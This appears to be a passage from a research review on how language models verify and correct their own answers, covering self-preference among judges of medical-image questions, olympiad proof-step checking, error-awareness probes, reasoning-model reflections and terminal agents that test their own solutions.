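The paper applies the same logic to 122,364 judgments, in which six judges each assessed 20,394 wrong answers. Its statistical model is

ln(odds of acceptance) = judge + author + dataset + own-error effect + random terms

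The own-error effect applies only when the judge is also the author, and each judge has its own. The random terms allow for questions and inputs that are unusually misleading, and for questions that mislead one judge in particular. A model with both fixed and random terms is called a mixed-effects model. Raising e to the own-error effect gives an odds ratio, the equivalent of the factor of 3 in the example:

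| Judge | Odds ratio for its own errors | 95% confidence interval | Acceptance of its own errors if it accepts 50% of comparable errors by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 | 90% |

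The percentages in the last column depend on the assumed rate of accepting other models' errors. If Qwen3-VL accepted 80% of other models' errors, the same odds ratio would mean it accepted 93% of its own. The conversion also applies to a single question, and the average difference across easy and hard questions is smaller.

### Belief, ignorance or style

All six models accepted their own errors more readily than other models', but such a gap can arise without favouritism, because a judge's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while other models' errors include some on questions the judge can answer. For example, a judge that knows the answers to half the questions might reject every wrong answer to those and accept 80% of wrong answers to the rest, whoever wrote them. It would then accept 80% of its own errors but only about 40% of other models', which is an odds ratio of 6.

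The random term for each combination of question and judge removes some of this effect, but probably not all of it, because such terms are estimated on the assumption that a judge's difficulty with a question is unrelated to whether the judge wrote the answer. A stricter test would use only questions that the judge and the other model both got wrong, with different answers.

A smaller experiment, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, tested whether the models simply prefer their own answers, right or wrong. As judges, they accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For right answers, the gap was 10.5 points. The preference was therefore stronger for wrong answers on average, by 7.1 points (confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). Much of that comes from Gemma-4, with a difference of 26.0 points, while the other five models average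 3.3. No single model's result was significant after correction for multiple tests. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the main analysis, favoured its own right and wrong answers about equally.

The paper concludes that a general preference for a model's own answers cannot fully explain the own-error effect. But such a preference is not evidence against shared belief, because shared belief would produce it too. A judge that compared every proposed answer with the one it would give would accept all its own answers, right or wrong, and would reject another model's right answer whenever its own was wrong.

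The models answered 1,503 of the questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, which gives more direct evidence that they held on to their errors. Only 8% of the new answers were right, while 76% repeated the same error or were compatible with it. Even on questions with two possible answers, where random guessing would be right half the time, only 14% of the new answers were right, so the models were not guessing afresh each time. However, one new answer per question cannot show that every sample would agree, and several of the paper's comparisons used temperature zero, which suppresses variety.

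A model sometimes accepts an answer only because it tends to accept whatever it reads. Phi-4 accepted some answers but gave different ones when it solved the same questions again. In 68 of these cases, the two answers were "yes" and "no", and Phi-4 accepted both as correct in 63 of them.

The paper does not identify why a model accepts its own wrong answers more readily than another model's, but it lists shared blind spots and answer style as possible causes. Linking the effect to mode collapse would require checking whether a judge is more lenient when a larger share of its samples agree.

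### How far medical images limit the result

Checking an answer about an image often means looking for the same detail again, so, unlike checking a logic puzzle, it is about as hard as answering. Five models also accepted wrong answers more often on the medical questions than on samples of general image questions, by 22 to 34 points. That comparison doesn't separate a model's own errors from those of other models, so it doesn't show whether the gap in acceptance between the two would be smaller outside the medical questions.

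The verdicts depended only weakly on the images. When the researchers replaced an image with the most similar one they could find for the same kind of question, the models still accepted 74% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 80% of the right ones. Some verdicts should have stayed the same, because a similar image may show the same finding. The six models are also small, most with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The results are good evidence about small models answering visual questions, but they may not apply to larger models that reason at length about text.

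### Judging steps in olympiad proofs

Larger models show a less uniform pattern. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (all since superseded) to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians graded each of the 1,860 steps and counted a step as wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake. The three models and 26 others then judged the same steps.

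| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |

Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's acceptance rates for correct steps varied least across the three models that wrote the solutions. Gemini was also worst at catching wrong steps in its own solutions. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 is the more reliable self-critic.

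The result for wrong steps doesn't establish an own-error effect, because GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini's mistakes may simply be more persuasive and therefore harder to spot. Every judge, including Claude, found Claude's mistakes the easiest to catch. The skill of the model that wrote the solution therefore affected these rates more than whether the judge was checking its own work. An own-error effect could still exist, but detecting it would require adjusting for lenient judges and persuasive errors, as the analysis of medical images did.

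Pandit and colleagues also find that models are usually more accurate at judging their own steps than at writing them, and suggest that verifying is easier than solving. But the comparison favours verification, because a judge that marks every step correct will agree with the human graders on exactly the share of steps that are correct. Its judging accuracy therefore equals the model's writing accuracy without any checking, and catching a few errors would raise it above that.

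Their test of repeated judgments is more informative. With gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, at its lowest reasoning setting, a majority vote over 4 to 16 verdicts was not meaningfully better than a single verdict. Letting the model reason longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9. This score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of correct steps accepted and the percentage of wrong steps caught. Longer reasoning can change how the model examines a step, while a majority vote still misses any mistake that most of the verdicts miss.

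### What a model registers about its own errors

A model that accepts a wrong answer may still contain information indicating that the answer is wrong. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for such information in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions by greedy decoding and stated its confidence, then judged each answer and gave a second one. Self-critique without outside help raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%, but the model still accepted 68% of its wrong answers and 98% of its right ones.

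Gemma accepted its more probable wrong answers about as often as its less probable ones, which is evidence against the claim that models are poor critics of their most probable answers. Among wrong answers, the average log-probability per token predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.481, about the same as chance. Gemma's stated confidence predicted it much better, with an AUROC of 0.737.

This counts against the simplest version of the claim but doesn't refute it. Token probabilities measure how likely one wording of an answer is, not the answer's total probability across all wordings. The researchers did not sample repeatedly to measure how often the model would give the same answer.

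Kumaran and colleagues explain the result with a distinction from research on human decisions. If confidence came only from the signal that selected the answer, it would always favour that answer, and the model could never detect an error. A second, partly independent signal could count against the answer, much as a person who cannot recall a name may still recognize that a suggested name is wrong.

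A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, predicted which errors Gemma would flag with an AUROC of 0.958. The probe used activations from the line break after the answer, before the model had read the request to check it. The best combination of outward signals, such as stated confidence, reached 0.715. The activations at the line break also had a causal role. Corrupting the model's representation of the answer almost abolished its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and restoring the activations at the line break alone recovered about 74% of that ability.

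The 0.958 measures how well the probe predicted Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer was right, so it shows only that the verdict was largely settled before Gemma was asked for it. Predicting which errors the model can fix would be better evidence of unused knowledge. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted which changes would turn out right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the outward signals did no better than chance. The result was stronger in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the probe reached 0.774 and the outward signals 0.568. Models therefore hold some usable information about their errors that isn't reflected in their stated confidence, though in Gemma's case it was weak.

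The study also lets one compare Gemma's own errors with wrong answers that the researchers planted. They report how well Gemma distinguished right from wrong (d′) and how strongly it leaned toward accepting (c), from which the rate of false acceptance follows:

P(accept | wrong) = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Gemma's own answers, d′ was 1.67 and c was −1.34, which gives a 69% chance of accepting a wrong answer, close to the reported 68%. For the most plausible planted answers, d′ was 2.57 and c was −0.78, which gives about 31%. Gemma was more than twice as likely to accept its own errors. Part of the gap is probably because Gemma's own errors occur only on questions it doesn't know, while planted answers can also appear on questions it does know.

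### Review in a separate session

Moving the review to a new session is an easy remedy to try. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested it with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of work in Korean: programs, technical documents and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. The model reviewed them in four ways, and the study scored the reviews by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of reported problems that were planted errors and the share of planted errors found:

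| Review | F1 | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| New session, with the work only | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| New session, with the work and the original request | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% | 22.7% |

Reviewing in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper had claimed an advantage over both. Song later found that 92% of the descriptions in one run of the single-review condition appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and excluded that run because nobody could confirm that the model had produced them. Including it would have made the advantage over a single review significant (p = 0.043). The new-session review ranked first in only one of the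 three runs.

Even the clearer result is confounded by language. The model reviewed in Korean when it stayed in the original session and in English when it started a new one. An automatic matcher compared its findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have disadvantaged the English reviews.

A new session removes the label marking a text as the model's own and the conversation that led to it. It doesn't change the model's probabilities for the facts, so it shouldn't help with errors that the model would make again. The judges of medical images all worked in new sessions and still favoured their own errors. Song's planted errors do not test this, because the model did not make them itself.

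### Review by another model

If a model is lenient toward its own errors, a different judge should catch more of them. In the experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong medical answers, replacing each model's verdict on its own work with verdicts from the other models would reduce the acceptance of wrong answers by about 17.6 points, but also the acceptance of right answers by 10.5. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, would rise by half the difference, or 3.5 points.

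A judge's strength can matter more than whether it differs from the model it judges. On the olympiad steps, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Choosing a judge from a different company does not guarantee a similar improvement.

Another model can also make the same error, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows, and may then accept the wrong answer for the same reason as the first. Models can agree even on questions with no right answer. *The Hivemind of Language Models*, a blog summary of the 2025 paper *Artificial Hivemind*, gives the example of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini all answering *Moon* when asked for an underrated science fiction film. This suggests that models from different companies can settle on the same default answer, though it doesn't show that they share factual errors.

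*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 23 models with people in 13 languages. In every language and by every measure of similarity, a model's answers to the same prompt were more alike on average than people's answers. The human sample was small, with about 90 answers per language against some 34,500 from the models. This comparison also measures similarity among a single model's answers, and a model can repeat itself without resembling other models. A second judge is less useful only if the models resemble each other.

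*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, 2026) distinguishes similarity among one model's answers from similarity between models. It compared 18 models on 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. The models expressed similar content but differed in vocabulary, structure and how they addressed the user. Across releases from 2024 to 2026, a model's own answers became more similar to each other on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while different models became less similar to each other on 14 of 21.

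Models have therefore become more repetitive without becoming more like each other overall. Similarity of meaning matters most when choosing a judge, because two models that state the same wrong fact in different styles will both accept it. Qiu did not measure shared errors, so growing differences in style are not evidence that a second model has become a more independent critic. The differences do mean that judges could favour their own errors partly because the style is familiar. The medical models had been told to answer concisely, which left them less room for style, but still some.

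### Asking the same model a narrower question

The study of medical images tested another remedy, MirageCheck, which rechecks answers the model has accepted and needs neither a second model nor outside information. The model first solves the question again without being shown the accepted answer. A separate call, which is not given the image, turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question, such as whether a finding is on the left or the right. In a new session, the model receives only the image and that question and records what it observes. A last call matches the observation to one of the two answers without being told which came first. The acceptance stands only if that answer is the original one.

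False acceptance fell from 71–73% to 40–45%, depending on which table in *Verification Mirage* one averages. Balanced accuracy rose from about 55% to about 60%, where 50% is chance. The method needed about nine calls per answer. The same model did every step, so a more specific question let it detect some of the errors it had previously accepted. But the method needs a rival answer for comparison, and in principle a completely collapsed model would only repeat its first answer.

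The researchers also fed the verdicts back to the models over five rounds of revision. With ordinary verdicts, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it ended at 41.3%, so the better verdicts prevented the loss but barely improved accuracy.

A small experiment suggests that judges do better when they are given the specific fact they need. Five of the models checked statements about whether a marked region lay to the left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. Their verdicts were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when the prompt supplied the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when it supplied the other coordinate, which was equally true but irrelevant.

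## What re-checking changes, with and without new evidence

A judge that receives the coordinate it needs has new evidence, but a model rereading its own solution has only the text it wrote and the memory it drew on, unless it can run a test or look something up. Two studies measured how much models improve their answers in these two situations. One follows reasoning models after their first answer to a mathematics problem, and the other follows agents (models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer) after their first solution.

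### After the first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer, then repeat the calculation or try another method before they finish. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this extra work achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight open reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A separate model marked every line that stated an answer to the problem, and human checkers agreed with 94% of a sample of 426 marked answers. The researchers call the text between two successive answers a reflection.

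More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections used between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens, and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. (The paper's own table of average lengths implies a range of 15% to 41% for the tokens.)

The models also re-checked most on the easiest problems. Magistral-Small stated an average of 9.3 answers per solution on MATH500, the easiest set, but 3.9 on AIME 2024. On MATH500, it wrote about 3,500 tokens before its first answer and 5,900 after it. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *The First Impression Problem*. They find that a model forms a guess as soon as it reads the question, often without writing it down, and tends to reflect excessively when its reasoning conflicts with that guess. If so, a model may re-check correct reasoning at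 length because its first guess was wrong.

A model may keep its first answer almost every time because it has collapsed onto that answer or because the answer was already right. Suppose a model gets 80% of its first answers right and corrects one in five of the wrong ones. Then 4% of its solutions contain a correction. If each solution states five answers, a first answer followed by four reflections, then 1% of all reflections are corrections. The low percentage in the paper is therefore compatible with a useful amount of self-correction.

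### How often a wrong first answer becomes right

The informative figure is the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects. Kang and colleagues don't report it for the eight models, but their accuracies set a lower limit. If a₁ is the accuracy of the first answer and a₂ that of the final one, then

share of wrong first answers corrected ≥ (a₂ − a₁) / (1 − a₁)

The true share is higher if the model also changed some right answers to wrong ones, because those losses reduce a₂. Averaged over the five sets of problems, the results are:

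| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers corrected, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
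| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |

The averages combine very different results on easy and hard problems. By the same formula, Qwen3-8B corrected 67% of its wrong first answers on the easier MATH500, but only 2% on AIME 2024 and 9% on AIME 2025.

Some of the corrections on MATH500 may not be real. If the marking model misread a line, it would count a correct first answer as wrong, and the final answer would look like a correction. Human checkers rejected 6% of the marked answers, which is more than Qwen3-8B's gain of 5.2 points on MATH500. AIME answers are whole numbers and easier to read, which could explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks.

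A later experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. The researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning when a small detector found the first answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the later reasoning had removed 3.8 of the 19.1 points of error, or 20%. It had removed more than half of the error on MATH500 and a little under a fifth on the two AIME sets. The detector could inflate these figures by mistaking an earlier line for an answer and stopping the model too soon. Still, both methods suggest that Qwen3-8B, the best of the eight models by this measure, corrects about one wrong first answer in five.

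Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, found lower correction rates on hard questions. They tested five reasoning models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and compared each model's first solution with its later ones. *FoE* reports a 75% to 83% chance that later solutions fail to fix a wrong first one, but these percentages are shares of all cases except those where both were right. When the first solution was wrong, the later ones were right in 5% to 8% of cases on AIME 2025 and 1% to 4% on GPQA-Diamond.

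In the same data, later solutions turned a right first solution into a wrong one at least 1.8 times as often as they fixed a wrong one. But Kang and colleagues found that final accuracy on AIME 2025 rose for all eight of their models. The two papers may be measuring different things, since a model can write a wrong later solution and still return to its first answer at the end.

### Corrections on the way to an answer

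Neither set of figures includes mistakes that a model corrects before it gives its first answer. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 7,900 tokens before its first answer and 3,300 after it. If it dropped a faulty step at token 3,000 and then answered correctly, Kang and colleagues would count that as a successful first try. A reasoning model's first try can therefore include a good deal of self-critique, and a low rate of correction afterward doesn't mean that the model rarely detects its mistakes.

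Some evidence suggests that models correct themselves better in this earlier phase. Jiang, Dong and colleagues inserted a message into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to signal an error the model had made near the start. When the model was still working on its first solution, it repaired the error in 67.1% of cases. During later solutions, it repaired the error in only about 5% of cases. In the rest, it changed the wording but kept the faulty logic (64.2%) or left the error alone (31.1%). Because the message signaled the error, this experiment measures how readily the model repairs an error more than how well it finds one.

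The contrast can be explained without mode collapse. By the time the model starts its second solution, its text already contains a finished answer that depends on the error, and everything it writes next is conditioned on that text. A model whose first answers vary widely could therefore show the same resistance later. Attributing the contrast to mode collapse would require showing that models with less varied first answers correct fewer of them, which neither paper tests.

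### Reflections as training material

Training on reflections makes models better, which is odd if reflections correct so little. Kang and colleagues took solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each solution after its first answer, its second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the original model write a final reply from there. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. The set with the shortest solutions covered 6,754 problems, and the set with the longest covered 3,405.

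The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set. With Qwen3-8B's solutions, training on six answers per solution instead of one raised accuracy by an average of 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and corrections for 0.3. With DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the gain was 3.8 points, of which corrections contributed 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra text exposes the model to several approaches to the same problem, which helps it choose a good one from the start. If so, variety within the training examples is useful even when every example ends in the same answer.

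Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In two models tested before and after it, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, but the gains from later corrections were only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

These training solutions mostly confirmed right answers and included few corrections, so a second experiment tested whether more corrections would help. For about 6,000 problems, the researchers had two solutions by Qwen3-8B, one that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right one. They built five training sets in which the share of problems with a correcting solution ranged from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one showed no upward trend, staying between 5.0% and 5.9% in Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% in Qwen.

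This seems to contradict Tsui's result, in which fine-tuning on written corrections taught Llama-3.1-8B to recover from many planted mistakes, but the two can both be true. The model often had the knowledge to fix Tsui's planted mistakes, while Kang and colleagues tested models' own errors on hard problems. All five of Kang and colleagues' training sets also contained long stretches of re-checking, so even the set without corrections could have taught the habit of re-checking. Tsui's experiments, including the one that added the word "Wait", changed that habit, but the habit can't supply a method that the model doesn't have.

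### Agents that run their own tests

Besides rereading its work, an agent at a command line can compile its program, run it on an example, or look at the file it was supposed to produce. The outcome of a test does not depend on how probable the model found its solution, so even a completely collapsed model could in principle learn from a test that its answer is wrong.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten terminal agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with three runs per task. Three language models, one of which (GLM-5.2) was also among the ten agents, read the record of each run and voted on when the agent first had a complete solution. To check whether that solution was right, independently of the agent's own checks, the researchers repeated the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment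 and ran the official tests, which the agent never saw. This procedure worked in 98% of attempts.

Agents checked their first solution in 99.53% of runs, although their basic instructions didn't tell them to. On average, the checks exposed 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.36% of those. Accuracy rose by 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the end of the run:

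| Agent | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Right if the check passed | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9% | 71.5% | 25.4% | 43.9% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25.3% | 70.6% | 30.6% | 50.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 32.7% | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 24.8% | 62.8% | 36.1% | 44.7% | 47.9% |
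| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 55.8% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 75.7% | 62.8% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Average | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 51.5% | 57.3% |

The four strongest agents detected a smaller share of their errors than the six Qwen models did, but they were not necessarily worse critics. A strong model makes fewer crude mistakes, so the errors left in its first solution are probably subtler and harder for any test to expose. Repair rates, however, rise steeply with ability. Luo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between an agent's repair rate and its final accuracy, though part of that correlation is automatic because every repair adds to final accuracy.

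### What a passed check is worth

Agents had a right solution in 31.9% of cases before checking, so the odds were 0.319/0.681, or 0.47. A right solution passed the agent's own check 90.25% of the time and a wrong one about 38.6% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a pass = 0.47 × 0.9025/0.386 = 1.10

which is a probability of about 52%. (Averaging the ten agents' own figures gives 51.5%.) A passed check therefore raises the chance that the solution is right from about one in three to about one in two. A failed check is much more informative, since 92.65% of the solutions that failed were in fact wrong.

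The pass multiplies the odds of being right by 2.34. Ten matching answers to a TruthfulQA question multiplied those odds by only about 1.1, as estimated from Liu's figures. That comparison favors the agents' checks because TruthfulQA's questions are misleading, and a factor of 2.34 is still modest for a test that actually runs. How much a pass helps depends on how often the agent was right at first. An agent that started at 80% would be right about 90% of the time after a pass of the same quality.

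More than a third of the wrong solutions passed because the agent decides what to test. An agent that has misunderstood the task may write a test with the same misunderstanding, and running that test provides little new evidence about the error. Many checks are also narrow, and the voting models counted a check as a pass even if the agent only confirmed that a file existed. The study doesn't show how many errors were missed because the test repeated the agent's misunderstanding and how many because the test was weak. Only the first kind would resemble a model repeating its answer when asked to check it.

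### Why the two gains are not comparable

The agents gained 25.4 points, compared with 1.4 to 3.5 points in mathematics, but the difference can't all be credited to tests. Most of the agents' first solutions were wrong, so they had far more room to improve. Dividing by the share of wrong first solutions, as before, narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The minimum correction rate is 17% for Qwen3.5-9B and about 60% for the four strongest agents, compared with 7% to 19% for the mathematics models.

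The remaining difference still reflects several causes. The agents included much newer and larger models, and being able to run a test is not the only way command-line tasks differ from mathematics problems. For example, a program may fail because of one misspelled name, which the error message shows.

The two studies also define a first attempt differently. A mathematics model gives its first answer after thousands of tokens of reasoning, whereas an agent's first complete solution may be a draft that it has never run. In one example from the agent study, GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof in the language Coq. It wrote the whole proof before compiling it, then fixed the one step that the compiler rejected. A programmer would consider that fix part of finishing the proof more than a review of it.

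The figures show signs of such unfinished work. Multiplying each agent's share of wrong first solutions by its detection and repair rates, then averaging the results, gives about 18.5 of the 25.4 points. Most of the other 7 points must come from wrong solutions that passed the first round of checks and became right as the agent kept working. This estimate is rough because the first and final accuracies cover slightly different sets of runs. The detection rate of 61.43% covers only the first round, so agents may eventually notice more of their errors than it suggests.

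Neither study isolated the value of new evidence. To do that, researchers would have to stop some of the agents from running anything after the first complete solution and let the others continue as usual.

### The same model with and without feedback

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) comes closer to that design. A model revised a flawed response with or without a user's comment on it, so only the information differed. On 1,000 naturalistic examples, the comment raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. On artificially damaged responses, the share rose from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the small one.

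These gains are good evidence that outside information helps, because the model and the flawed response stayed the same, but they are weaker evidence that models overlook their own errors. A revision counted as successful if it fixed the issue in the user's comment, and some of those issues may have been preferences that self-critique could not reveal. The large model also resolved most issues without help.

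### Repeating a known mistake

Learning that an answer is wrong doesn't always lead a model to a better one. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. This psychological test consists of trick questions, each with one right answer and a tempting wrong one. The models had to write four questions at a time without copying published test items. Three language models graded the questions, and a question failed if any grader found a violation.

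Only 23.0% of the first questions were valid. The models then learned which ones had failed, explained what had gone wrong, wrote themselves advice and tried again, after which 44.1% were valid. When a second attempt also failed, it broke the same kind of rule as the first 85.4% of the time. Much of that repetition would occur by chance, because a few kinds of violation were very common. Shuffling the failures at random gave a repeat rate of 74.7%, so the models repeated the same kind of mistake about 11 percentage points more often than chance.

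In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, reasoning incorrectly that it was not part of the test. After the failure, it gave the same justification and submitted the same riddle. The model seems to have been stuck on a familiar answer, and writing a critique didn't change that. However, the researchers didn't sample repeatedly from the original prompt, so we don't know how likely o4-mini was to choose the riddle in the first place.

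The improvement to 44.1% is close to what fresh attempts at the failed questions would give. If each had the same 23.0% chance of success as the first attempt, the total would be 0.230 + 0.770 × 0.230, or 40.7%. In one version of the task, models had to find and adapt existing trick questions, and they reached 60.2%, well above the 49.4% that fresh attempts would give. In the other, they had to invent questions, and they reached 28.1%, slightly below the corresponding 31.4%. Retrying without a critique did about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, although a written explanation of the failure did somewhat better.

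Most of the gain therefore seems to come from knowing which questions to replace. Outside information of this kind also inflated the early results on self-correction. The grading adds some uncertainty, since the graders agreed only moderately with human judges (a kappa of 0.54). The paper reports that reasoning models gained less than the others, but in its figures for individual models, the average gain is the same for both groups, about 22 points.

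### When the feedback is correct and the model still fails

Detailed feedback should leave less room for repetition. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave five models up to ten chances to correct each wrong answer. The models were Llama 3.3, two versions of Llama 4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. It had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but a filter removed the final answer from its comments.

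Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the feedback correctly. On GPQA, they ended 3 to 8 points below it. A classifier attributed most of the errors that the two Claude models never fixed (62.8% to 100%, depending on the task) to the model's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback.

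Detailed feedback did help. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, 26.7 points more than when told only that its answer was wrong, a difference of eight of the 30 problems. But the paper uses "resistance" for all the remaining errors, whether the model keeps its answer or accepts the criticism and still can't do the step correctly. In a multiplication task with unfamiliar rules, no model scored above 20% after ten rounds, which looks more like inability.

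The clearest sign that models cling to rejected answers comes from multiple-choice questions. The models often returned to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong, even though ruling out each rejected option would have led them to the right answer to a four-option question by the fourth attempt. The Llama models ran at temperature zero, which makes repetition more likely, but the prompt changed after every round, so they weren't repeating an identical calculation.

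Raising the temperature a little in each round made the answers more varied but barely improved accuracy. The researchers got better results by having the model write 25 answers, discarding any it had already tried, and picking one of the rest at random. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, though accuracy stayed below the target. Repeating rejected answers was therefore part of the problem, and the model could often produce alternatives that it didn't choose on its own.

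The researchers also tested whether models resist feedback more when they are confident in their first answer. On five-digit multiplication, that answer's average token probability did not predict whether the model would later succeed, and tests with other models and datasets gave the same result. Like the similar result for Gemma, this is evidence against a simple link between probability and poor self-critique, but both results rely on the probability of a single wording. The models also got stuck on mostly different questions, which is some reason to try another model when one stops improving.

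### Training agents to check their own work

Luo and colleagues tried to train the agents to check their work better. The model in training (the student) works on a task until it has a complete solution. GLM-5.2 then takes over with the same files and history, checks the solution, repairs any errors and checks again. If the result passes the official tests, the run becomes a training example, but the student learns only from the part that GLM-5.2 wrote. The examples show the student how to find and fix its own mistakes.

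With about 7,500 examples per model, success at the first attempt on TerminalBench rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points. Training the same models on complete runs by GLM-5.2, for the same tasks, helped much less:

| Model | Before training | Trained on complete GLM-5.2 runs | Trained on checks of its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
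| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks that the training didn't cover, training on complete runs lowered accuracy by 6 to 26 points. Training on checks changed accuracy by −2.2 to +4.3 points.

On average, first solutions on TerminalBench became 5.5 points more accurate, and the gain from later correction grew by 7.2 points. Later correction thus contributed more than half of the improvement, compared with less than a third when Kang and colleagues trained models on reflections. The share may be higher on TerminalBench because the agents could run tests and because their training examples dealt with their own mistakes instead of another model's.

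In an experiment relevant to the second difference, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of examples that differed only in which model had written the first solution. The model scored 33.3% when the first solutions were its own and 29.2% when they were GLM-5.2's. Its scores with first solutions from two larger Qwen models fell in between. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 5 points, so the ranking is tentative.

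After the training, the share of tasks that a model completed at least once in three runs rose by about 15 percentage points for all three models, for instance from 37.1% to 52.8% for Qwen3.5-9B. The training therefore did not narrow what the models could solve within a few attempts, but three runs are too few to detect the losses that Yue and colleagues found at hundreds of samples.
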